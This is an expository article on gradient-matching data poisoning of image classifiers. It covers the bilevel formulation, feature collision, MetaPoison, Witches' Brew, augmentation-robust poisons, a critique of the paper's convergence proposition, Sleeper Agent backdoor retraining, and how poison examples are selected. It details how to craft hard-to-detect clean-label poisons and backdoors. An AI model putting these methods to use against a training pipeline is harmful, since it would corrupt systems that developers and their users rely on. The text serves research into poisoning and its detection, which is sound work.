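# Gradient-matching data poisoning: how strong an attack can be and how easily it is detected

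## How altered training data changes a model

Data poisoning is the alteration of training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker does not alter the model directly. Someone else collects the data, trains a model in the ordinary way, and ends up with one that, for example, labels a particular photograph of a parrot as a dog. Data poisoning is older than deep learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Concern has increased as training sets have grown, because developers now scrape images and text from the web or accept uploads from users, and nobody can inspect every item.

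Gradient matching, introduced in 2020, is one way to compute the alterations. It changes a small share of the training examples, usually each by a small amount, so that ordinary training moves the model toward the attacker's outcome. To escape detection, an attacker has to alter few examples, and only lightly, which usually weakens the attack.

### Loss, gradients and training steps

A neural network is a function $F(x, \theta)$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its parameters, also called weights: a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Each training example pairs an input $x_i$ with a training target $y_i$, the value the model should predict. In image classification that is a label such as "dog". The loss measures how far the predictions are from the training targets, averaged over all $N$ examples:

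$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The gradient is the vector that says how the loss changes with each of the $p$ parameters:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_p}\right)$$

It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training steps go against it. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step:

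$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta)$$

The *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses a toy loss with two parameters, $0.1\theta_1^2 + 2\theta_2^2$. At the point (−5, −2), this loss is 10.5 and its gradient is (−1, −8). One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameters to (−4.9, −1.2), where the loss is about 5.3. Real training repeats such steps many thousands of times, each time computing the gradient on a small random batch of examples. The batch gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so a poisoner can influence training through each poison (one altered training example), which contributes to the parameter update whenever it appears in a batch.

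Whether a push helps the attacker depends on its direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $g$ and $h$:

$$\cos(g, h) = \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert}$$

For two gradients, this number is called their alignment. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction), and doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors. A small step $-\eta g$ changes any other loss, with gradient $h$, by roughly $-\eta\, g \cdot h$. If the alignment is positive, a step that lowers the first loss therefore also lowers the second, even though the step was computed only from the first.

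### What the attacker knows and can change

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the architecture (how the network's layers fit together) and the training settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system. Gray-box attacks cover the wide range in between, where the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or the model but not its training data. White-box assumptions are rarely realistic, but Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that they are useful for putting an upper bound on the damage.

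An attacker without access to the victim's weights can train a surrogate model, compute the poisons on it, and hope they also work on the victim. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) take this approach in *Witches' Brew*, the paper that introduced gradient matching. They assume the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its random starting weights, its batch order, or the random crops and flips applied to images during training.

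*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that alter labels, inputs, or both. Flipping labels is the crudest version. When the model predicts a quantity instead of a class, the attacker can alter the recorded outcome instead of a label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes attacks on regression that choose which records to poison and rewrite their outcomes. Some authors use "poisoning" more broadly. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. Gradient matching is data poisoning in the strict sense, since the victim does all the training.

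Much of the literature also requires attacks to be clean-label, meaning that every poison still carries the label a human would give it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues coined the term in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) and gave practical reasons for the restriction. The attacker needs no access to the labelling process and can leave images on the web for a scraper to find, and a reviewer who checks the labels will find them correct.

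To keep the labels plausible, the attacker limits how much any one value in a poison can change. This limit is called the perturbation bound, written ε, and for images it is usually measured in steps on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel brightness. The attacker also limits the poisoning fraction, often called the budget, which is the share of the training data that the attacker alters. Geiping and colleagues usually keep the fraction below 1% and ε at 16 or less.

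### What the attacker wants

The attacker may want to change the prediction for a single input, the target example. Geiping and colleagues imagine a scanner that classifies luggage. The attacker poisons a few of its training images so that it will pass one particular suitcase as safe, without altering the suitcase itself. The scanner works normally until it scans that suitcase, and tests on held-out data show nothing wrong. An attacker who controlled the labels could do this easily by adding a picture of the suitcase labelled "safe" for the network to memorise. Research on targeted poisoning therefore concentrates on the clean-label case, in which the attacker cannot change labels.

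A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. It works on any input that carries the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a target example in advance. But the attacker must be able to alter inputs after deployment as well as training data beforehand.

Other attackers want the model to perform badly overall. NIST calls this an availability attack and notes that the victim can usually detect it by monitoring ordinary measures such as accuracy, because the attack is meant to lower them sharply. A backdoor or targeted attack barely changes these measures.

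### Poisoning as two nested problems

All of these goals have the same mathematical form. The attacker picks the data, and then the victim's training picks the parameters. For one target example $x^t$ that the attacker wants the model to label $y^{\text{adv}}$, Geiping and colleagues write it like this, with $\Delta_i$ for the change to training input $i$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

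No entry of $\Delta_i$ may exceed ε in absolute value, and $\Delta_i$ is zero for every example the attacker cannot alter. This is a bilevel problem, because one minimisation sits inside another. The attacker's loss, on the left, depends on the poisons only through the trained parameters.

Because the poison affects the final parameters only through training, an attacker who wants to improve it by following a gradient has to know how those parameters would shift if one pixel of the poison changed. For simple models with a single best solution, the attacker can calculate this shift by differentiating the conditions that the solution satisfies. The direct calculation inverts a $p \times p$ matrix, where $p$ is the number of parameters. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, the time this takes grows with $p^3$ and the memory with $p^2$. For a model with a million parameters, which is small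 by current standards, the matrix has a trillion entries. Other methods need less computation, but they still require the victim's training problem to be solved exactly, which doesn't happen with neural networks.

The alternative is to treat training as one long formula and differentiate through it. The parameters after step 1,000 depend on the poison directly, through the gradient at that step, and indirectly, through the parameters after step 999, and so on back to the start. The obvious method is to store the parameters from every step, which uses a lot of memory. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this by running a shortened training run backwards and recomputing the parameters at each step.

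Numerical error is another obstacle besides memory. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) put a full run in their experiments at about 100,000 steps and warned that numerical error builds up with each one. Even a perfect calculation would describe only one run. The victim starts from random weights and shuffles the data randomly, so poisons that fit one run exactly may fail on the next.

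### Attacks before gradient matching

Early attacks targeted models for which the inner problem, training on the poisoned data, is easy to solve. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They trained it on 100 images of two handwritten digits, added one image with a false label, and adjusted that image's pixels step by step to raise the error. In their example runs, this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The change to the image was visible, as the lower part of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. The attack also assumed knowledge of the victim's training data. Biggio and colleagues called this assumption generally unrealistic but defended it as a worst case.

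Five years later, Muñoz-González and colleagues extended the approach to small neural networks. On a spam-filtering task with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the data raised the error of a network with one hidden layer to as much as 25%, compared with 30% for linear models. According to Huang and colleagues, the method did not work on deep networks.

Shafahi and colleagues sidestepped the bilevel problem in 2018 with a heuristic called feature collision. Most of a deep network's layers act as a feature extractor, $f$, which turns an image into a list of abstract features, and the last layer draws a boundary between classes in that feature space. The attacker takes a base image $b$, for example a frog, and looks for a poison $p$ that still looks like the frog but has nearly the same features as the target example $t$, an airplane:

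$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

The number $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the frog. The victim trains on the poison with its correct label, "frog", and the decision boundary moves to put the poison on the frog side. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) explains that the airplane is close to the poison in feature space, so it ends up on the frog side too.

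Shafahi and colleagues found that one poisoned image was enough when the victim kept the feature extractor fixed and trained only the last layer. All 1,099 of their trials on a dog-versus-fish task succeeded, and accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. They acknowledged that the task favoured the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 trainable weights for 1,801 training examples and so could fit every example, including the poisoned one.

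When training updated all the layers, the network's early layers changed until the poison's features looked like a frog's again, and the network still classified the airplane as an airplane. To prevent this, the attackers overlaid a copy of the target example at 30% opacity on each of 50 poisons. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the trained model does what the attacker intended, was then about 60% on a bird-versus-dog task, though the model still started from pretrained weights. The attack also needs a good guess at the feature extractor. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the model, and identifies differences between extractors as the obstacle when the attacker doesn't. When Huang and colleagues tried feature collision in 2020 on networks trained from scratch, it succeeded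 in 0% of cases at every poisoning fraction.

MetaPoison approximates the bilevel problem. It takes two training steps on the poisoned data rather than following a whole training run, measures the attacker's loss at the result, and differentiates back through both steps to update the poisons. To avoid fitting the poisons to one particular run, it averages over 24 surrogate models at different stages of training and restarts each from new random weights when it has trained long enough.

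On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, attacks that poisoned 1% of the data succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. The same kind of attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose architecture and training method are hidden from users, succeeded more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

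The drawback of Huang and colleagues' method was the amount of computation it required. Geiping and colleagues put it at 8,893 epochs, or passes through the training set. They multiply three steps (two look-ahead and one clean update) by two for differentiation, 60 rounds of updates and 24 models to get 8,640, then add 253 epochs of pretraining. (The pretraining sum they print comes to 276, a negligible difference.) Huang and colleagues reported about six GPU-hours for 500 poisons. Both figures can be true because CIFAR-10 is a small dataset. An epoch takes much longer on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, and Geiping and colleagues judged that the method required too much computation to be practical there. Gradient matching drops the look-ahead and only tries to make the poisons' gradient point in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's goal. Five years later,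 NIST still described it as the state of the art in targeted poisoning.

### Why detection matters

A poisoned example affects the model only through its term in the training loss. If the victim deletes it before training, it contributes no gradient, and the computation used to craft it is wasted. NIST calls this kind of cleaning data sanitisation and lists several methods, including outlier detection, clustering, and rejecting any example that lowers the model's accuracy. Accuracy checks are of little use against a targeted poison, which barely changes accuracy. Searching for unusual examples is more promising, which is why attackers limit what they change.

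Fendley and colleagues complain that authors use "stealthiness" both for poisons that are hard to detect and for attacks that alter only a small fraction of the data. These are different limits, and an attack can meet one without meeting the other. For example, a single conspicuously altered image is a tiny fraction of a large dataset but is easy to detect.

A program may still detect altered images that fool a person. In Poison Frogs, the attack succeeded less often with fainter overlays, but the overlays became noticeable at 50% opacity. Shafahi and colleagues thought that at 30% a human labeller would almost certainly still see a frog. Two years later, Geiping and colleagues classed such overlays as easy to detect, citing a method that compares each example's features with those of its neighbours.

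## How gradient matching steers training

An attacker who controlled the labels could make a network classify a photograph of an otter as a "Labrador retriever" by adding the photograph to the training data with that label. The photograph would affect the network's parameters only through its gradient. If slightly altered pictures of real Labradors, all correctly labelled, produced a gradient in the same direction, training on them would cause the same mistake.

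Geiping and colleagues built their 2020 method on this idea. In slides for a conference talk, they describe the fall in the attacker's loss as a side effect of ordinary training on the poisons. Researchers still use the method as a benchmark. For example, *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning training data, includes it among its test attacks.

### The objective and the algorithm

The attacker starts with a surrogate model that has the victim's architecture and is already trained on clean data. For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues downloaded one. The surrogate's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed while the attacker computes the poisons.

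With this model the attacker first measures how far the target example is from the wanted error. The adversarial loss is the loss the target example would have if its label were the attacker's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

Its gradient, the adversarial gradient, is the one the mislabelled otter would contribute to training. The attacker then picks $P$ training images that already belong to the class $y^{\text{adv}}$, in this case Labradors, and adds a small random change $\Delta_i$ to each. Ideally their average gradient would equal the adversarial gradient:

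$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

If this held at every $\theta$ that the victim's training passes through, a step on the poisons would have the same effect as a step on the mislabelled otter. Geiping and colleagues considered that infeasible, because the lengths of gradients vary dramatically over the course of training. They therefore match only the direction, and minimise one minus the cosine similarity:

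$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta) = 1 - \cos\!\Big(\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)\Big)$$

This matching loss is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. It depends only on the sum of the poisons' gradients, so a single poison's gradient can point well away from the adversarial gradient as long as the others cancel the difference.

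To lower $\mathcal{B}$, the attacker computes how it changes with each pixel of each poison and adjusts the pixels slightly. If a pixel has then changed by more than the perturbation bound ε, the attacker cuts the change back to ε, a step called projection. The attacker repeats both steps many times, runs the whole procedure from several random starting points, and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$. The poisons then go into the training set with their original, correct labels.

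Unlike feature collision, the matching loss involves the parameters of every layer, so it still applies when the victim trains the whole network. Each adjustment to the poisons requires one extra differentiation, of the parameter gradient with respect to the pixels, and uses only those images, not the full dataset. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days to poison ImageNet on their hardware, while gradient matching took less than four GPU-hours.

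An exact match is usually impossible even at a single $\theta$, because the poisoner can change the gradient only through the training images. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) compares the poisoner with a stronger attacker who takes part in distributed training and can submit any gradient. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 adjustable values, so poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, gives the poisoner about 1.5 million values, each confined to a narrow range. ResNet-18, the 18-layer network used in many of these experiments, has about 11 million parameters, and the gradient has one component for each.

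### A two-parameter example

A linear model with two parameters is small enough to follow by hand. Its prediction is $F(x, w) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(F(x, w) - y)^2$. The gradient for one example is then the error times the input:

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = \big(F(x, w) - y\big)\, x$$

Suppose training has reached $w = (1, 0)$. The model predicts 0 for the target example $(0, 1)$, and the attacker wants it to predict 1. The error relative to the attacker's goal is −1, so the adversarial gradient is $(0, -1)$. A training step in the opposite direction would increase $w_2$, the only parameter that affects the prediction for the target example.

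The attacker may not insert the target example. The attacker controls one training example, $(1, 0)$ with label 2, and may change its second coordinate by a small amount $\delta$. The model predicts 1 for the poison $(1, \delta)$, so the error is again −1 and the gradient is $(-1, -\delta)$. Its alignment with the adversarial gradient is

$$\cos = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}}$$

One training step of size $\eta$ on the poison moves the parameters to $(1 + \eta,\; \eta\delta)$, which raises the prediction for the target example from 0 to $\eta\delta$. Most of the step changes $w_1$, which does not help the attacker.

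| Change to the poison, δ | Alignment | Target output after one step of 0.1 | Adversarial loss after the step (0.5 before) | Target output once the model fits the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.451 | 0.40 |

The alignment increases with $\delta$ without ever reaching 1, so an optimiser will increase $\delta$ to its bound. For small changes the alignment is almost equal to $\delta$, so halving the perturbation bound roughly halves both the alignment and the effect of a step. Making the attack harder to detect in this way also makes it weaker.

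The last column shows what happens if training continues on the poison alone. The gradient shrinks as the model's prediction for the poison approaches 2 and is zero once it reaches 2. With $\delta = 0.5$, training therefore stops moving the model at $w = (1.8, 0.4)$, well short of the attacker's goal. Other data in the batch also weaken each step. If the poison is one of 100 examples and the model already fits the other 99, averaging reduces the effect of a step to $\eta\delta/100$.

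The label matters as much as $\delta$. If it were 1, the model would already fit the poison, so the gradient would be zero and no value of $\delta$ would have any effect. If it were 0, the poison would push the prediction for the target example in the wrong direction. The poison's effect on training comes from its residual, the distance between the recorded training target and a reference model's prediction, which a defender can also measure. This becomes important for models that predict quantities, such as world models, which predict the next state of an environment from the current state and an action.

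In the example, the inner product of the two gradients is the product of the two errors, (−1) × (−1), times the inner product of the two inputs, which is $\delta$. A similar rule applies to each fully connected layer of a deep network. If $h_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$ and $d_i$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, then

$$\langle g_i, g_j \rangle = (h_i \cdot h_j)\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

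So two examples push such a layer's weights in the same direction when their inputs to it are similar and they require similar corrections, or when they differ in both respects. *TraceGuard* (2026) bases its filter for poisoned image-and-text data on this factorisation and on the same first-order estimate of how one training step changes the attacker's objective. It argues that suppressing the alignment among the poisons to avoid the filter would also weaken their combined effect.

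Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, use a single gradient step to estimate how hard a target example is to poison. Starting from a clean model, they step against the adversarial gradient and record the smallest step size at which the model gives the attacker's label. They call this the poisoning distance, and computing it requires no poisons. In the two-parameter example, a step against the adversarial gradient raises the target output by $\eta$, while a step on the poison raises it by $\eta\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the poison is a tenth as effective as the mislabelled target example would be.

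### Why the attack matches direction

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a gradient, even though a longer gradient moves the parameters further. If the poison in the example had the label 1.1 instead of 2, its gradient would be $(-0.1, -0.1\delta)$. Its alignment would be the same, but a step would have a tenth of the effect.

The cosine objective came from work on privacy. In federated learning, users keep their data and send only gradients to a central server. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, reconstructed users' images by searching for an image whose gradient pointed in the same direction as the one the server had received. They argued that the length of a gradient mainly reflects how well the current model already fits the example. The direction carries much more information, because the angle between two examples' gradients determines how a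 step on one changes the prediction for the other. They also noted that matching by cosine is the same as matching by Euclidean distance after scaling both gradients to length 1. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

Geiping and colleagues compared the two objectives in *Witches' Brew* by crafting poisons with each on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned and ε = 16. The attack success rate was 91.25% with cosine similarity and 61.25% with Euclidean distance. Each figure averages ten randomly chosen attacks, each tried on eight newly trained victims. The standard errors are about 6 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The 91% also depends on which targets were drawn. Xu and colleagues later ran 900 attacks on images of airplanes, also with 1% of the data poisoned, and the average success rate was 79%.

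The gap probably arises because the two gradients differ so much in length. A well-trained surrogate classifies the otter as an otter with high confidence, so the adversarial gradient is long. It also classifies the Labradors correctly, so their gradients are short. An optimiser that minimises Euclidean distance will use part of its small pixel allowance to lengthen the poisons' gradient, whereas one that maximises cosine similarity can use all of it to match the direction.

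Narrow networks are an exception. Geiping and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 (the number of channels in its layers, normally 64 at the first stage) and found that Euclidean matching gave the stronger attack below a width of 16. Only cosine matching improved as the networks became wider, and they suggest that it can use the greater capacity of wide networks. They do not explain why Euclidean matching works better in narrow ones. Some later attacks match the gradient's size as well as its direction, including the one in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024).

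The best direction also depends on the attacker's goal. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) analysed older attacks by comparing the length and direction of the poisons' gradients with those of clean data. For attacks meant to ruin overall accuracy, they expected long gradients pointing almost directly opposite the clean ones (a cosine near −1). A targeted attack only has to add a component along one adversarial gradient, which is easier to hide than opposing the clean data as a whole.

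### Simulating the victim's augmentation

Victims usually shift, crop or flip their training images at random so that the network learns to ignore such differences. This data augmentation can ruin a poison because the attacker has tuned the changes to individual pixels, and after a shift of a few pixels those changes may no longer produce the intended gradient.

Geiping and colleagues dealt with this by simulating augmentation while crafting the poisons. Before each evaluation of $\mathcal{B}$, they apply a random shift and crop, and sometimes a horizontal flip, to every poison. These operations are differentiable, so the attacker can still compute how each original pixel affects the gradient of the transformed image. Changes that work only at one exact position help little on average, so the optimisation produces changes that still work after the transformations.

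In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, again with 1% of the data poisoned and ε = 16, all the attacks succeeded when neither side used data augmentation. When the victim augmented its data and the attacker had not allowed for it, the success rate fell to 32.5%. It rose back to 91.25% when the attacker simulated augmentation too. An ensemble of eight surrogate models without simulated augmentation reached 78.75%, so simulation was an adequate substitute for ensembling, which takes much more computation.

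The 100% figure therefore applies to a victim who trains without augmentation, although augmentation is standard in image classification. The 32.5% figure applies to an attacker who ignored augmentation, so it isn't evidence that augmentation is a reliable defence. Attackers who accounted for augmentation simulated the same kinds of shifts and flips that the victim used, so the results don't show how well the poisons would survive a transformation the attacker had not expected.

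### When a training step helps the attacker

The two-parameter example covers one step on a single poison. Geiping and colleagues' Proposition 1 is a general result on when ordinary training lowers the adversarial loss. It assumes that this loss has a lower limit and that moving the parameters by some distance changes its gradient by at most $K$ times that distance. The constant $K$ measures how sharply the loss can curve.

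A standard inequality, the descent lemma, follows from this assumption. For any change $s$ in the parameters,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta + s) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \cdot s + \frac{K}{2}\lVert s \rVert^2$$

The middle term is the straight-line estimate of the change, and the last term allows for the worst possible curvature. The victim's step is $s = -\eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the ordinary training loss on the poisoned dataset. If $\gamma$ is the angle between the training gradient and the adversarial gradient, substituting the step gives

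$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta + s) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta\,\lVert \nabla L \rVert\,\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \rVert \cos\gamma + \frac{K}{2}\,\eta^2 \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$$

The adversarial loss must fall if the second term on the right outweighs the third. Dividing both by $\eta \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$ and rearranging gives the condition

$$\eta K < 2\cos\gamma\; \frac{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla L \rVert}$$

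A positive step size can satisfy this only if the alignment, $\cos\gamma$, is positive. Even then, a step that is too long may overshoot to where the adversarial loss is rising again. Geiping and colleagues use a looser form of the lemma, without the ½, so their condition lacks the factor of 2.

Their paper is inconsistent about the ratio. The statement of the proposition has the training gradient in the numerator and the adversarial gradient in the denominator. The proof and the derivation here have them the other way round. *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (Fowl, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's two lead authors, repeats the mismatch but restores a step size missing from one line of the proof.

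The two-parameter example confirms that the ratio is correct in the proof and inverted in the statement. Suppose $\delta = 0.5$ and the poison has an unrealistic label of 101. Its gradient is then $(-100, -50)$, more than 100 times as long as the adversarial gradient, and $K$ is 1. The condition in the statement allows step sizes up to almost 50. But a step of size 1 moves the target output from 0 to 50, far past the attacker's goal of 1, and raises the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 1,200.5. The condition in the proof limits the step size to less than 0.004. A step that small raises the output to at most 0.2 and lowers the loss.

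According to the second half of the proposition, the adversarial gradient shrinks to zero if the alignment stays above some fixed positive number from some point in training onward. Training would then approach a stationary point of the attacker's loss, usually a local minimum, even though the victim never computed that loss.

This conclusion needs a further condition, as the example also shows. Suppose the victim trains on the poison alone, with its original label of 2, $\delta = 0.5$ and a step size of 0.1. The alignment is 0.45 at every step, and every step satisfies the corrected condition. Yet training converges to a target output of 0.4, where the adversarial gradient still has a length of 0.6. The proof wrongly assumes that the victim always takes the longest permitted step. Once the model nearly fits the poisons, their gradients shrink and the actual steps become far shorter than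 the limit. The conclusion would hold if the steps also stayed above a suitable minimum length.

None of this undermines the experiments, because a targeted attack can succeed without reaching a stationary point. It only has to lower the adversarial loss until the attacker's label scores higher than the others. The proposition also describes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, while the victim models in the experiments were trained on random batches with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The proposition is best read as explaining why a positive alignment helps, not as a guarantee that the attack will work.

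### How long the alignment lasts

Geiping and colleagues call continued alignment the strongest assumption in their proposition. The attacker optimises $\mathcal{B}$ at a single parameter vector, the trained surrogate's, but the victim starts from different random weights and passes through thousands of other vectors.

There is also a difference between what the attacker optimises and what the proposition requires. The matching loss involves only the poisons' gradient, while the proposition concerns the gradient of the whole training loss, most of which comes from clean data. If $f$ is the poisoning fraction, and $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples, then

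$$\nabla L \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = (1 - f)\; g_{\text{clean}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + f\; g_{\text{poison}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

Training on clean pictures of otters teaches the network to recognise otters, so the first term on the right is often negative. When it is negative and $f$ is 1%, the average poison must push more than 99 times as hard along the adversarial gradient as the average clean example pushes against it. The length of the poisons' gradient therefore matters again, although $\mathcal{B}$ does not depend on it.

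One reason to expect the alignment to carry over is that an attacker with no perturbation bound could turn a poison into an exact copy of the target example. Since the poison's label is already $y^{\text{adv}}$, the two gradients would then be identical at every parameter vector. The image reconstructions in *Inverting Gradients* suggest that minimising the matching loss can produce such a copy when the changes are unbounded. With a tight bound, the poison remains far from a copy, and how much of the alignment remains at other parameter vectors has to be measured.

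In 2020, Geiping and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on clean data and another on poisoned data. They computed the cosine between each batch's gradient and the adversarial gradient, then averaged it over each epoch. The average was positive for both networks in the first phase of training. Later it stayed positive for the poisoned network but was negative for the clean one, so ordinary training was correcting the error the attacker wanted. Since these were gradients of whole batches, the poisoned examples must have outweighed the clean data on average.

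This supports the assumption, but less firmly than the paper's caption suggests by calling the alignment "strictly positive". Fowl's thesis limits that claim to "after a small number of epochs", which is compatible with the proposition, since the proposition only requires alignment from some point onward. A bigger problem is that the results are averaged over each epoch, so they cannot show that the alignment was positive at every step. With 1% of the data poisoned and batches of 128 images, a batch contains 1.28 poisons on average, and about 28% of batches contain none. Many individual steps probably moved the network away from the attacker's goal.

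The alignment was also very small. In Fowl's plots, the vertical axis runs from about −0.05 to 0.1 for the whole of training, and from −0.03 to 0.01 after epoch 14. Geiping and colleagues argue that the sign matters more than the size, partly because so many batches contain few or no poisons. Thousands of small effects can add up, but under the proposition's condition, a cosine of 0.01 is enough only if the steps are short or the adversarial gradient is far longer than the training gradient. *Witches' Brew* plots this condition during training, using a rough estimate of $\eta K \approx 1$ because nobody knows $K$ for a real network. At that value, a cosine of 0.01 would require an adversarial gradient more than 100 times as long as the training gradient.

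Alignment can also reverse completely, as it does when one more example is added to the two-parameter model. Suppose the victim trains on the clean example $(1, 0)$ with label 1 as well as the poison with $\delta = 0.5$. The only parameters that fit both are $(1, 2)$, so training eventually takes the target output from 0 to 2. The alignment is positive until the output passes 1 and negative from then on, and the adversarial loss ends at its starting value of 0.5. In classification, overshooting like this would usually suit the attacker, but the example shows that positive alignment at the surrogate's parameters doesn't guarantee positive alignment for the rest of training.

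Optimising the poisons at several parameter vectors should make the attack stronger if dependence on a single one is a weakness. Souri, Fowl and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agent* (2021) with a backdoor version of gradient matching, in which the adversarial gradient is averaged over many images carrying the trigger. They suspected that the poisons were fitting too closely to a surrogate trained on clean data, whereas the victim would train on poisoned data. So they periodically retrained the surrogate on data containing the current poisons, then continued optimising the poisons at its new parameters. On CIFAR-10, four rounds of retraining raised the attack success rate from 63% to 85%, and eight rounds gave 86%. On ImageNet, two rounds raised it from 22% to 44%.

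Souri and colleagues also tracked the cosine between the poisons' gradient and the adversarial gradient while the victim trained. It was far higher for their full attack than for a basic version, and the attacks succeeded 85% and 34% of the time, respectively. The full attack also used a more careful method of selecting images, so this comparison doesn't show how much retraining alone improved alignment. Retraining alone did increase success, from 63% to 85% with the same selection method.

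## Choosing the examples and limiting the change

Before lowering the matching loss, an attacker decides which training examples to alter and how much to alter them. The optimisation can only use gradients that these examples can produce within the chosen limit, so a poor choice of either weakens the attack. Both decisions also affect what a defender can find.

### Which examples to alter

Geiping and colleagues take their poisons from the class the attacker wants the network to predict, because training on a picture labelled "Labrador" raises the "Labrador" score for that picture and for anything the network represents similarly. In 2021, Souri and colleagues found that their backdoor attack succeeded 42% of the time when they drew poisons from every class, compared with 85% when they drew them from the class the attacker wanted.

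Attackers usually choose examples from that class at random, which requires a list of labels but no model. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes random choice as the default in existing attack implementations. It argues that this is good enough when the attacker can also change labels, but leaves room for improvement when the labels must stay correct.

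Souri and colleagues rank the images of the wanted class by gradient norm instead. This is the length of the gradient that one example contributes at the surrogate's parameters:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F(x_i, \theta), y_i) \rVert$$

The attackers poison the images with the largest gradient norms (lengths), because they expect examples with more influence on training to make stronger poisons. The cosine objective ignores the length of the poisons' combined gradient, but that length affects the victim's training steps. For a classifier's last layer, the length of the gradient is proportional to the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label. If the surrogate assigns a probability of 50% to the label "Labrador" for one image and 99% for a similar image, the first image's last-layer gradient is therefore about 50 times as long. In their tests, ranking by gradient norm raised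 the success rate from 34% to 63%.

Other scores select much the same images, the "hard" examples that the model has not fitted well. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) lists the loss on each example and the number of forgetting events, which is how often the network gets an example right during training and later gets it wrong.

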